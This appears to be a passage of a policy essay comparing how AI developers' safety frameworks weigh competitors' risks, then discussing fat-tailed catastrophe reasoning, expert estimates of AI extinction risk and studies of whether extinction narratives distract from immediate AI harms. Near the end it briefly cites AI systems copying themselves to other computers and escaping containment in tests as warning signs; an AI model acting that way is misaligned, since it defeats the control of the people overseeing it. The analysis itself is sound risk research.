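Several of these rules have changed since GovAI's brief. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and last amended it in July. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its main safety document, the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 version to Astra.

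| Company | Date of rules | How other models count |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Other developers' risks can help to justify a release, but the company must also report the absolute risk |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | For misuse, similar public models with few safeguards suggest that a release adds little |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | The company may adjust its safeguards to a competitor's, under four conditions |
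| Meta | February 2025 | A model is critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | The company counts what a model adds to existing tools, including open models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | The company counts what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Meta's test is the most permissive if read literally. If two companies each had a model that could enable the same attack, withholding either one would not prevent the attack, so neither model would count as critical. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice. Google DeepMind is more selective. Its rules on releasing models that could automate AI research don't list competitors' weak safeguards as a reason to accept more risk, although the company may still match others' protection against theft.

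Anthropic made the largest change. It had promised to bring the absolute risk of its own models down to an acceptable level whatever others did, although a footnote allowed it to lower its protections if competitors were careless. The company now says that if it paused while others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but adds that this has not happened yet. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy used to start from strong future safeguards and now starts from weaker ones, which Anthropic will strengthen if its competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower the safeguards it already had.

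The new policy also says that if Anthropic relies on the small-addition argument while the risk from the whole industry is high, the company must describe how its models compare with competitors' and what it has done to get governments to act. If the argument plays a major role in a decision, the company's board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

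Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They agree that no company can solve the problem alone, and they think an honest policy is better than a promise nobody would keep. They say the old footnote would have given Anthropic a reason to call its added risk small even when it wasn't. But they worry that other companies will weaken their promises without reporting any more than before. They also argue that if competition prevents any company from being careful alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. The same holds for any company that cites its competitors' behaviour, which may be a reason not to act alone but is also a reason for a law that binds all of them.

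### Should the baseline stay fixed?

Anthropic's reasoning also supports a case against fixed baselines. Suppose attackers can already download a model as capable as the new one. The new model still looks dangerous compared with what was available in 2021, so its maker holds it back. This deprives doctors and programmers of a useful tool without hindering the attackers. It will happen more often as time passes, because a fixed baseline attributes to each new model everything that earlier models already made possible. Testing a model against the tools of 2021 is also becoming harder because search engines now have AI built in.

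These are good reasons not to let a fixed baseline decide every release, but it still shows how far the total has risen. A company can publish both figures. Anthropic comes close, since it promises to report the absolute risk that remains for each threat and to admit when that risk is high, even if its own share is small. But reporting a high total doesn't lower it. Someone has to be able to act on the report, and the company may have explained in it why it can't do so itself.

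### Whether other people's recklessness is an excuse

A separate, moral objection is that others endangering people is no excuse for doing the same. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules by arguing that a competitor had killed more passengers.

A defender of the small-addition argument can accept the aviation example. The competitor's crashes don't make anyone safer on the first company's planes, so any deaths caused by lowering that company's standards would be additional. Publishing information that is already in every library is different, because it may add no deaths. Refusing to publish it lets the company avoid complicity but protects nobody. Anthropic adds that a careful company that stops competing loses the chance to do safety research.

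This reply works when the harm would happen anyway, but it is less convincing when every contributor can say the same. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. If none of the mine operators protects the worker, each can correctly say that its precautions would have made no difference. In some jurisdictions, courts would still hold every operator liable.

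The example also shows how a regulator's position differs from a company's. If one, two or three of the five mines protect the worker, the worker still gets cancer. If four do, only one exposure is left and the worker escapes. The marginal risk of each mine was zero, but a rule covering all five would have prevented the death. The US Supreme Court faced a related argument about small contributions to global warming in *Massachusetts v. EPA*.

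### At least as good as the old system

European railways, by contrast, use existing risk to limit new risk. Under a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, a new system must be "globally at least as good" as the current state of the art. Engineers who replace a signalling system, for example, would have to show that the new one is no more dangerous than the old. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar comparison for AI systems that replace an existing process. It is designed for cases where nobody has a reliable record of the right answers, and so nobody can measure how often either system is wrong.

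The railway principle and the competitor clauses both judge a new risk relative to something else, but in opposite directions. A new railway system must match the state of the art, while the clauses let a company move towards the standards of a less careful competitor. Ten releases that each added 5 percent to the risk would all fail the railway test, so risk can't build up through a series of small increases.

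However, the principle works better when something new replaces the old than when it is added to it. A second railway line can be as safe as the first and still add accidents, because trains now run on both. Similarly, a new open model doesn't remove the old ones from people's computers. Even if it is no more dangerous than they are, it may still add harm because it is better known or easier to use, or because people combine it with the old ones in harmful ways.

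Anthropic has adopted a weak version of the same idea. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, the company promises to make a significant effort to match it, but it doesn't promise to delay a release until it succeeds.

### When a small addition is a good reason

Someone deciding on a law should compare the harm with the law to the harm without it, counting everyone the law would cover. By that test, the argument that a new risk adds little to existing harm is strong against a rule that stops chatbots from repeating what any chemistry textbook explains. People could still find the information in libraries, so the rule would protect almost nobody and inconvenience many students.

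The argument is also fairly strong against a national rule on open models if people could easily download equally capable ones from abroad. But the lawmaker would have to check that the foreign models were as capable and as easy to use, and consider whether other countries might adopt the same rule.

The argument that a new risk adds little to an existing harm is weak if the rule would prevent a series of small additions, or if the addition is called small only because nobody has measured it. It is weaker still when a company compares its model with competitors that the same law would bind. Each competitor could make the same argument, just as several mines that together caused a worker's death could each say that it had added little to the risk.

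Even a truly small addition may be worth preventing. The chemical plant in the industry's manual, for example, adds 0.15 lung cancers a year. If a filter that removes the emissions costs $50,000 a year, preventing each cancer costs about $333,000, which many towns would consider cheap. If the filter costs $50 million a year, that figure rises to about $333 million, and the small addition is a good reason not to regulate the plant.

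## Ranking risks by their worst case

A chemical plant that causes one extra lung cancer every seven years does about the same damage every decade. Other hazards do no damage for decades and then kill millions of people. Several writers have argued that the toll so far is the wrong measure for such hazards. They include Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge; Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist; Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about probability; and Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher.

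*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) opens by quoting Posner's book *Catastrophe* (2004), which is about very unlikely events that would do sudden and enormous harm. Posner thought it was hard to respond to them rationally, partly because their probability is often unknown. Ord adds in *The Precipice* (2020) that people usually learn to control a danger by trial and error, but nobody would be left to learn from extinction. The number of past human extinctions is no guide to the risk either, because any generation that counts them will find none.

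These writers disagree about what to do instead. Posner, Weitzman and Ord mostly want to estimate the chance of a disaster and weigh it against the size of the loss. Taleb thinks a few risks are so bad that society should refuse to take them, whatever the benefits. But all four would reject an argument based only on how many people flu or cars have killed.

### Twenty years without a death

Suppose a hazard has a 1 percent chance each year of killing 10 million people, while an existing harm steadily kills 40,000 people a year. The hazard's expected toll is 0.01 × 10,000,000 = 100,000 deaths a year, two and a half times that of the existing harm. But the chance that the hazard kills nobody in 20 years is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. Someone who compared the records after such a period would find 800,000 deaths from the existing harm and none from the hazard, and would wrongly rank the existing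 harm as the greater risk.

A quiet record is some evidence of safety, though less than people might expect. Suppose an official initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the 1 percent hazard is real and a 50 percent chance that there is no danger. The expected toll is then 50,000 deaths a year. Twenty quiet years are certain if there is no danger and 82 percent likely if the hazard is real, so after seeing them the official should lower the chance that it is real from 50 to 45 percent (0.82 ÷ 1.82). The expected toll falls to 45,000, still higher than the existing harm's. A quiet century would lower it to about 27,000.

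Severe pandemics come close to this example. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) uses records of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945 to estimate that the present chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza is about 1 in 400 a year. Scaled to today's population, such an epidemic would kill around 45 million people a year, so its expected toll is more than 110,000 deaths a year. The true figure may be lower, because the study left out epidemics that vaccines or drugs had ended.

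### When a few events make up the average

Statisticians often describe harms of this sort with a Pareto distribution. The chance that an event kills more than x people is then

(m ÷ x)^α

where m is the size of the smallest event counted and α, the tail exponent, sets how quickly larger events become rare. The table takes m as 1,000 deaths. The least that each group of events can add to the average is its share of all events multiplied by the lowest toll in the group.

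| Deaths in the event | Share of events if α = 2 | Adds to the average at least | Share of events if α = 1 | Adds to the average at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 75% | 750 | 50% | 500 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 18.8% | 375 | 25% | 500 |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 4.7% | 188 | 12.5% | 500 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 1.2% | 94 | 6.3% | 500 |

If α is 2, each row adds half as much as the row above, and the average is 2,000 deaths. If α is 1, every row adds at least 500 more deaths and there is no last row, so the distribution has no finite average. If α is below 1, each row adds more than the row above. The average of the events recorded so far would still be finite, but it would jump whenever an event larger than any before it occurred.

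Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, examined 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least 1,000 people. Half of them killed fewer than about 76,000, but the average was 4.9 million. Their estimate of α works out at about 0.62, and Marani and colleagues, who measured deaths per year relative to world population, got 0.71. No epidemic can kill more people than exist, so the real average must be finite. When Cirillo and Taleb allowed for this limit, they got an average of 7 million, well above the historical average.

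In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, the physicist Álvaro Corral (2020) reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and showed that a log-normal distribution, which has a finite average, could explain the data equally well. He generated artificial epidemics from it, and their statistics looked just like those of the real ones. His estimate of the exponent α also rose as he restricted the data to larger epidemics, which shouldn't happen if a single exponent describes the tail.

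This is a good objection to the claim that the average is infinite, but it gives little support to relying on the death toll so far. Cutting off Corral's fitted curve at the world's population still gives an average of more than 10 million deaths per epidemic, at least twice the historical average. Both sides also agree that a few giant epidemics account for most of the deaths.

The shape of the tail matters even more when nobody has observed the bad outcomes. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, compared two distributions for eventual global warming if carbon dioxide doubled. He set both to give a 50 percent chance of at least 3°C and a 15 percent chance of at least 4.5°C, so they matched over the range scientists knew best. The chance of 10°C or more was 1.4 percent on the fat-tailed Pareto distribution and less than 1 in a million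 on the thin-tailed normal one.

For Weitzman, the importance of extreme outcomes depends on how fast damage rises relative to how fast probabilities fall, so a fat tail alone does not make them important. In a well-known economic model, 10°C of warming would reduce world output by only 19 percent. If that happened two centuries from now, Weitzman calculated, it would be equivalent to cutting annual growth from 2 to 1.9 percent. He found such a small loss hard to believe for a climate last seen tens of millions of years ago, but admitted that nobody knows the right figure.

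### Cars and contagion

A crash in one city rarely causes crashes in others. If road deaths were independent of one another, a country that expected 40,000 a year would almost always record between 39,400 and 40,600. Real totals vary more because weather and the economy affect everyone's driving. But even during the pandemic, when American road deaths rose unusually steeply, they increased by less than a fifth, from about 36,000 in 2019 to 43,000 in 2021.

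Because infections multiply, a 25% error in estimating how many people each infected person infects becomes a ninefold error in the number of cases by the tenth round of infection. If each person infects two others, that round has 1,024 cases for every original one. If each infects 2.5 others, it has about 9,500.

Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, points out that growth rates can be well behaved even when deaths are not. Suppose an outbreak grows by a factor of X = e^r, and the chance that r is larger than y is e^(−λy), so that very fast growth quickly becomes unlikely. X is larger than x when r is larger than ln x, and the chance of that is:

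e^(−λ ln x) = x^(−λ)

The size of the outbreak has a Pareto tail with exponent λ. If λ is 1 or less, the average size is infinite, even though the average growth rate is finite. Real outbreaks slow down once people change their behaviour or most have been infected, so the formula fits best in the early weeks, when governments have to decide.

In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) used this difference to argue against the epidemiologist John Ioannidis. Ioannidis and his co-authors had calculated that in 17 of 24 hard-hit places, people under 65 ran about the same daily risk from COVID-19 as from driving 13 to 101 miles. Taleb and colleagues rejected the figure and argued that it would mislead even if it were correct, because car accidents aren't contagious. A commuter deciding whether to go to work could reasonably use a comparison like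 this, but a health minister could not, because it leaves out the people the commuter may infect.

### "The ordinary flu"

In early 2020 many commentators said that influenza was a greater danger than the new coronavirus. On February 4 a friend asked Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, about the virus. He replied that the risk from "the ordinary flu is much much greater", though the virus was worth watching. At the end of March, after both of the friend's parents had caught COVID-19, Aaronson published the exchange as an apology in *On “armchair epidemiology”*. He thought his reply had been correct, strictly speaking. By late February he had accepted that millions might die, but he took a few more weeks to feel any urgency, and he blamed the delay on a fear of looking foolish.

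The law professor Cass Sunstein, who had once run the White House office that reviews regulations, made the argument more fully in a Bloomberg Opinion column that February. He said that nobody could yet say how large the threat was, but that many people were more scared than they had reason to be. He suggested telling alarmed city residents that their risk of infection was probably much lower than their risk of flu or strep throat. He worried that needless cancellations would damage the economy.

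By March 26 Sunstein had changed his mind. In Bloomberg Opinion's *This Time the Numbers Show We Can’t Be Too Careful*, he cited an estimate that moderate social distancing would prevent 1.7 million American deaths in seven months. A second team had put the net benefit of stricter measures at about $5 trillion. He still rejected the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should guard against serious harms before the science is certain. He used the same cost-benefit method as before, but with a forecast of deaths instead of the current level of risk. The statistician Andrew Gelman complained in *Stasi’s back in town* that Sunstein had corrected his position without examining how he had gone wrong.

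Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb (2020) had raised the alarm much earlier. In *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens*, they urged governments on January 26 to restrict travel and contact at once. Taleb and Bar-Yam later recalled, in *The UK's coronavirus policy may sound scientific. It isn't*, that there were fewer than 2,000 reported infections and fewer than 60 deaths at about that time. Norman and colleagues argued that air travel would spread the virus faster than past epidemics suggested. They also warned that a few "superspreaders" could make early estimates of contagion too low, and that people without symptoms might be infectious, in which case temperature checks at airports would fail.

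Their general judgement was right, but they overstated parts of the case. They wrote that nearly all the uncertainty pointed towards a worse outcome. Deaths lag behind reported cases, which makes a new disease look milder than it is, but doctors also miss many mild cases, which makes it look deadlier. The travel restrictions they wanted could also fail. At the end of January, the US government barred most foreign travellers who had recently been in China, but the virus still spread through the United States.

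Aaronson concluded that people should trust those who had been right early. One of his readers asked how many other contrarians had been wrong. A person who raises the alarm at every outbreak will eventually be right about a pandemic, so the January warning has to be judged together with the false alarms.

### Ebola and terrorism

Ebola is the obvious test because several of the same people argued about it in 2014. That October, Sunstein cited the tens of thousands of Americans who died on the roads or from flu and said the risk of Ebola in the United States and Europe was far lower. In InvestmentNews' *Why Ebola is scarier than it should be* (2014), he wrote that in those places "the only thing most people have to fear is fear itself". He was right, since doctors diagnosed four cases in the United States, and only two of those patients, both nurses, had caught the disease there.

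Taleb took the opposite side. According to Business Insider's *Nassim Taleb*, he called the argument that Americans should worry more about cancer "the empiricism of the idiots", because the number of Ebola infections was doubling every 20 days. The epidemic had reached about 10,000 reported cases that month. At that rate of growth, it would have passed five million within six months, but it ended at roughly 30,000.

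This doesn't quite refute Taleb, because his main demand was for urgent action in Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea. A large international effort followed, and nobody knows how far the epidemic would have spread without it. Sunstein could be right that the typical American was safe while Taleb was right that the outbreak needed stopping at its source. The comparison with cancer gave someone in Ohio a good reason not to panic, but it didn't justify keeping doctors and money from Liberia.

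The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart calculated that an American's yearly chance of dying in a terrorist attack was about 1 in 3.5 million, counting the attacks of September 11, 2001, and that drowning in a bathtub was more likely. Justin Fox objected in Bloomberg that the comparison misused statistics. Household accidents are many small, unrelated events, so their total hardly changes from year to year. Fox also argued that terrorists attack the political order, and that bathtubs are useful.

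Fox's statistical point is correct. A terrorist attack can kill thousands of people at once, and an average over a few decades depends heavily on whether it includes 2001. But Mueller and Stewart also calculated how many attacks the extra American spending on domestic security, about $75 billion a year, would have to prevent to be worth its cost. For attacks doing $100 million of damage each, such as a successful car bomb in Times Square, the answer was 1,667 a year, or more than four a day. Nobody thought the country faced anywhere near that many. A terrorist with a nuclear weapon could do far more damage, so the calculation is a weaker argument against measures aimed specifically at nuclear material.

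### What people could have known

Forecasters didn't find the coronavirus clearly different at the time. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander reports in *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020) that on February 20 a group of people with excellent forecasting records gave only a 3 percent chance that there would be more than 200,000 cases a month later, as there were. American share prices had reached a record high the week before.

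Still, some relevant differences were visible in advance.

| | Ebola in the United States, October 2014 | Coronavirus, early February 2020 | Terrorism in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one case cause others? | Yes, but mostly through close contact with people who are visibly ill | Yes, easily, and perhaps from people without symptoms | Sometimes, through imitation |
| Had anyone contained it before? | Yes, in earlier African outbreaks | Not this virus, and it had already reached many countries | Attacks had continued for decades without runaway growth |
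| Most important unknown | Whether the epidemic in West Africa would keep growing | How it spread and how many it killed | Whether terrorists could obtain a nuclear or biological weapon |

In his 2014 column, Sunstein gave a reason of this kind when he noted that many familiar diseases spread far more easily than Ebola. In his February 2020 column, he gave no such reason and relied instead on the low number of infections at the time, which would also have been low at the start of a pandemic.

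The evidence was mixed. Health authorities had contained SARS, a related virus, in 2003. *A Novel Coronavirus Emerging in China*, a medical article from January 2020, noted that SARS and MERS, another relative, had spread largely inside hospitals, where it is easier to trace and isolate patients. It also reported that the West African Ebola epidemic had a death rate of 63 percent but was contained, so the deadliest virus isn't always the most likely to cause a pandemic.

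Alexander thinks the failure of February 2020 was less about the predictions than about how people used them. Suppose an expert had thought there was a 10 percent chance of an epidemic that would kill 1.7 million Americans. The expected toll would have been 170,000, several times that of a bad flu season, even though the expert could truthfully have said the epidemic probably wouldn't happen. Alexander praises the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who had warned about both Ebola and the coronavirus. She was right about the scale of one of the two, but he argues that someone who advised people to prepare shouldn't be scored that way.

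How many false alarms are acceptable depends on their cost. If early precautions cost $50 billion and would certainly prevent a pandemic that costs $5 trillion, they are worthwhile whenever the chance of the pandemic is above 1 percent. Near that threshold, about 99 out of 100 alarms would be false. If the precautions work only one time in five, the threshold rises to 5 percent. A commentary in the Anchorage Daily News (2020) used the scares over Ebola and Zika to explain why people were worrying too much about the coronavirus. But even if every outbreak carried a small chance of disaster, we would expect several in a row to pass without one.

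### Fear that ignores the odds

Sunstein attributed public alarm to probability neglect, the habit of focusing on how bad an outcome would be and overlooking how likely it is. He cites an experiment by Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich in which people would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a painful but harmless electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, they would pay $1 and $18. The shock aroused stronger feelings than the loss of money, and people hardly noticed that its probability had become 99 times larger.

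The experiment is a good reason for people to distrust their own fear, and it applies to many who want to rank risks by their worst case. A commentary in HuffPost explained American anxiety about Ebola and, even more, about terrorism in the same way. But how much people fear a risk is a separate question from how dangerous it is. *Does the COVID-19 pandemic refute probability neglect?* (2020), in the *Journal of Risk Research*, argues that Sunstein wasn't justified in applying the idea to either terrorism or the pandemic. People who treat a 10 percent chance as zero also neglect probability. The remedy in both cases is to estimate the probability and multiply it by the harm, as Posner and Weitzman already recommended.

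### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Multiplying a loss by its probability has its own difficulty, because if the loss is large enough, even a minute chance of it outweighs everything else. The difficulty is worst when the loss is treated as infinite. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) argues that the destruction of humanity or of the natural world would be an infinite harm. Any chance above zero, multiplied by infinity, is infinite, so no finite benefit could justify taking the risk.

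They reach this conclusion partly by considering repeated risks. A 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin looks reasonable in a single round, but a gambler who keeps taking it has about a 10 percent chance of being ruined within 1,000 rounds and a 63 percent chance within 10,000. This reasoning is sound for risks that society runs again and again, but it applies less to a risk that people run once, or one that they learn to reduce as they go.

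Treating extinction as infinitely bad causes a bigger problem, because a 1 in 10 chance of it and a 1 in a billion chance would both count as infinitely bad, so nobody could rank them. Banning a technology might also carry a tiny chance of extinction, for instance if people later needed it to stop a plague. Taleb and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the principle to harms that could spread around the world and never be undone. They apply it to genetically modified crops, which can breed with wild plants, but not to small-scale nuclear power, because they think an accident would do only local damage.

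These limits make the principle usable, but they also make it depend on probability again. Someone still has to decide whether a modified crop could really ruin the planet or whether that is only imaginable, which is a judgement about likelihood. Most biologists would judge this very differently from Taleb.

Weitzman proved a related result, which he named the dismal theorem. Under certain assumptions about fat tails and risk aversion, the expected loss from a catastrophe has no upper limit. The economist William Nordhaus (2010) replied that this holds only under limited conditions. Weitzman himself put a very large but finite value on avoiding extinction, and concluded that an analyst has to look far into the tail before trusting the answer.

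Giving the worst case a finite value also helps prevent the cruder mistake of treating a small chance as a certainty. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said in 2001 that if there was a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it as a certainty. That exaggerates the expected loss a hundredfold. A 1 percent chance of a nuclear attack justifies a lot of effort, but less than a certain attack would.

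### Numbers that nobody can check

The probabilities in these calculations are often close to guesses. In his 2009 paper, Weitzman assumed a 5 percent chance that a doubling of greenhouse gases would eventually warm the world by more than 10°C, and called such figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". Opponents can fairly ask why anyone should weigh a made-up number against a count of actual deaths.

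One answer is that leaving the number out amounts to using zero, which is also made up and usually less plausible. Another is to work backwards, as Posner suggested, by dividing what a government spends on preventing a disaster by what the disaster would cost. If it spends $10 million a year to prevent a disaster that would cost $100 trillion, it is acting as if the money lowers the yearly chance by about 1 in 10 million. People who disagree about the true probability might still agree that this one is absurdly low. Mueller and Stewart's 1,667 attacks come from the same kind of calculation, but there the implied number was absurdly high, so the method doesn't automatically favour spending more.

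Research can also improve a poor estimate of a risk. In 2011 Weitzman thought there was about a 15 percent chance that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by 4.5°C or more. Ten years later the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, judged that the warming would very likely be between 2 and 5°C. Weitzman's probability for extreme warming therefore looks too high. He was right that the evidence of his time could not rule it out, but part of that probability reflected what scientists had not yet learned.

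### Disasters caused by precaution

Sunstein's main complaint about the precautionary principle is that it defeats itself, because precautions have dangers of their own. In the three months after September 11, many Americans drove instead of flying. He reports that more than 300 of them died as a result, more than the number of passengers killed on the four hijacked planes. Expensive rules can also kill people by increasing poverty and unemployment. He notes that the $5 trillion benefit of social distancing would shrink or disappear if the economy took long enough to recover.

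Anyone who ranks risks by their worst case should therefore judge a proposed rule by its worst case too. At worst, banning a new energy source may lead to decades of deaths from coal smoke, while requiring its makers to report accidents creates some unnecessary paperwork.

Timing also matters, because a small, reversible measure at the start can make a drastic one unnecessary. Taleb and colleagues describe lockdowns as a consequence of governments' failure to quarantine travellers early, and say that lockdowns can do lasting damage. The argument for acting early is persuasive when the measure works and officials lift it if the danger fades, but less so when it creates a permanent agency or powers the government won't want to give up.

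### Estimates of AI catastrophe

People who worry about AI catastrophe reason in much the same way. Unlike AI's present harms, such a catastrophe has no victims to count, but that doesn't rule out a fairly high risk. The strength of their argument then depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and experts' estimates vary enormously.

In 2020, Ord estimated a 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger gave a figure above 10 percent for a single decade. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and their median answer was a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent. Researchers asked about the same outcome happening specifically because people could not control AI gave a median of 10 percent. The second event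 is included in the first, so it cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, but the wording evidently mattered.

A 2022 forecasting tournament (Karger and colleagues, *Forecasting Existential Risks*) found a larger disagreement. The median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median forecaster with an excellent record on other questions gave 0.38 percent. The two groups exchanged arguments for months and hardly changed their estimates.

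With 8 billion people alive, the forecasters' 0.38 percent chance means about 30 million expected deaths, or 390,000 a year until 2100. The specialists' 3 percent chance means about 3.1 million a year. Road crashes kill roughly 1.2 million people a year worldwide. AI therefore ranks below cars on the forecasters' estimate and above them on the specialists', even without counting the future generations who matter most to Ord.

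None of these groups has a record of predicting extinctions, and nobody will be able to reward them for being right. AI researchers know how the systems work, but they may have chosen the field because they already thought AI would be extremely powerful. The forecasters have good records on questions that were settled within a few months or years, but that may not help much with a question about 2100. Both surveys also predate the AI systems of 2026. A government could learn more from evidence like that in the table on Ebola and the coronavirus. For AI, this would include whether systems can copy themselves to other computers and whether companies have managed to contain them in tests.

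As with lives saved per dollar, the value of a particular law depends on how much it would reduce the risk, not only on the total probability. A law that removed one-thousandth of the forecasters' 0.38 percent would save about 30,000 lives in expectation, which would justify considerable expense. If it removed only a millionth, it would save about 30. Legislators can't yet tell from any survey which estimate is closer.

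## Does attention to one risk take it from another?

Voting down a rule on a new risk helps the victims of an existing harm only if attention or other resources the rule would have used go to them instead. A legislator would need to know whether that would happen before relying on the priority argument, even if they knew exactly how likely an AI catastrophe was. Häggström's two possibilities, that total attention is fixed or that it grows with the alarm, apply to any pair of risks. Economists would call the two causes substitutes if effort on one reduces effort on the other, and complements if it increases that effort.

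Whether attention to one risk takes it from another seems to depend on the resource. People's capacity for worry is less limited than the news they share or the hours an agency's staff can work.

### Five headlines about extinction

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran the most direct test for AI. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from the first half of 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

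Each experiment had four groups. Three of them read five headlines each, with the opening lines of the articles. The first group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, the second about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines, all in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

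Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first experiment asked how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed up likelihood and severity, so the second experiment asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third asked all three questions. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings.

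| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
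| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, a few will look significant by chance, so they adjusted the p-values upward.

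The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Nearly all the ratings of immediate harms rose too, though mostly by amounts that could be chance. The exception, and the only result that supports the distraction hypothesis, is a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment. It just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not reappear in the third experiment, whose results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A simple average of the second and third experiments gives a fall of roughly 0.15 on a ten-point scale. If reading about extinction makes everyday harms seem less serious, the effect is probably small.

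People in the experiments saw five headlines once, which is very different from three years of news coverage. Ratings also don't require people to choose between risks, so someone who is worried about everything can give every risk a ten. The researchers did ask people to rank risks and invited them to sign a petition, which is closer to making a choice, but they used only the ratings to test for distraction.

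An opinion survey also can't show what lawmakers do. A senator may still worry about biased software but use the committee's only open hearing slot for extinction risk because a famous scientist has agreed to testify. Lobbyists, donors and party leaders influence that choice, and none of them were in the sample. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as humanlike, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but says they leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Hoes said only, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that talk of distant dangers does not necessarily make people less watchful about current ones.

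### The finite pool of worry

Psychologists had been testing the same idea on climate change for years. Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so when one concern grows, others shrink. The recession that began in 2008 seemed to confirm this, because people in Britain and the United States became less concerned about the climate as the economy got worse.

COVID-19 was a better test, since it arrived suddenly and frightened almost everyone. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) questioned the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, three months into lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was as serious as before. On the fourth, its seriousness "for you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Asked which was the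 bigger threat to the world's future, 55 percent chose climate change and 33 percent chose COVID-19.

Large climate protests and severe fires in Australia between the two surveys could have hidden an effect by raising concern while the pandemic lowered it. Evensen and colleagues thought this unlikely, since few respondents had joined the protests and hearing about these events was not associated with any change in their views. They suggested instead that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. That would also explain why the recession had a larger effect, since the issue was less familiar in 2008.

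In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) tracked worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China through the pandemic. As people became more worried about COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. This is some evidence against the finite pool of worry hypothesis, which Weber, one of the researchers, had proposed.

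There is also evidence that worry can spread from one threat to another, which *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* calls affect generalization. In *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025) analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from autumn 2023. Of those who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56 percent were highly worried about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44 percent of those least affected by the war. The survey took place only once, so it can't show that the war caused the difference. Anxious people may be more likely to report both a large effect of the war on their lives and high worry about extreme weather.

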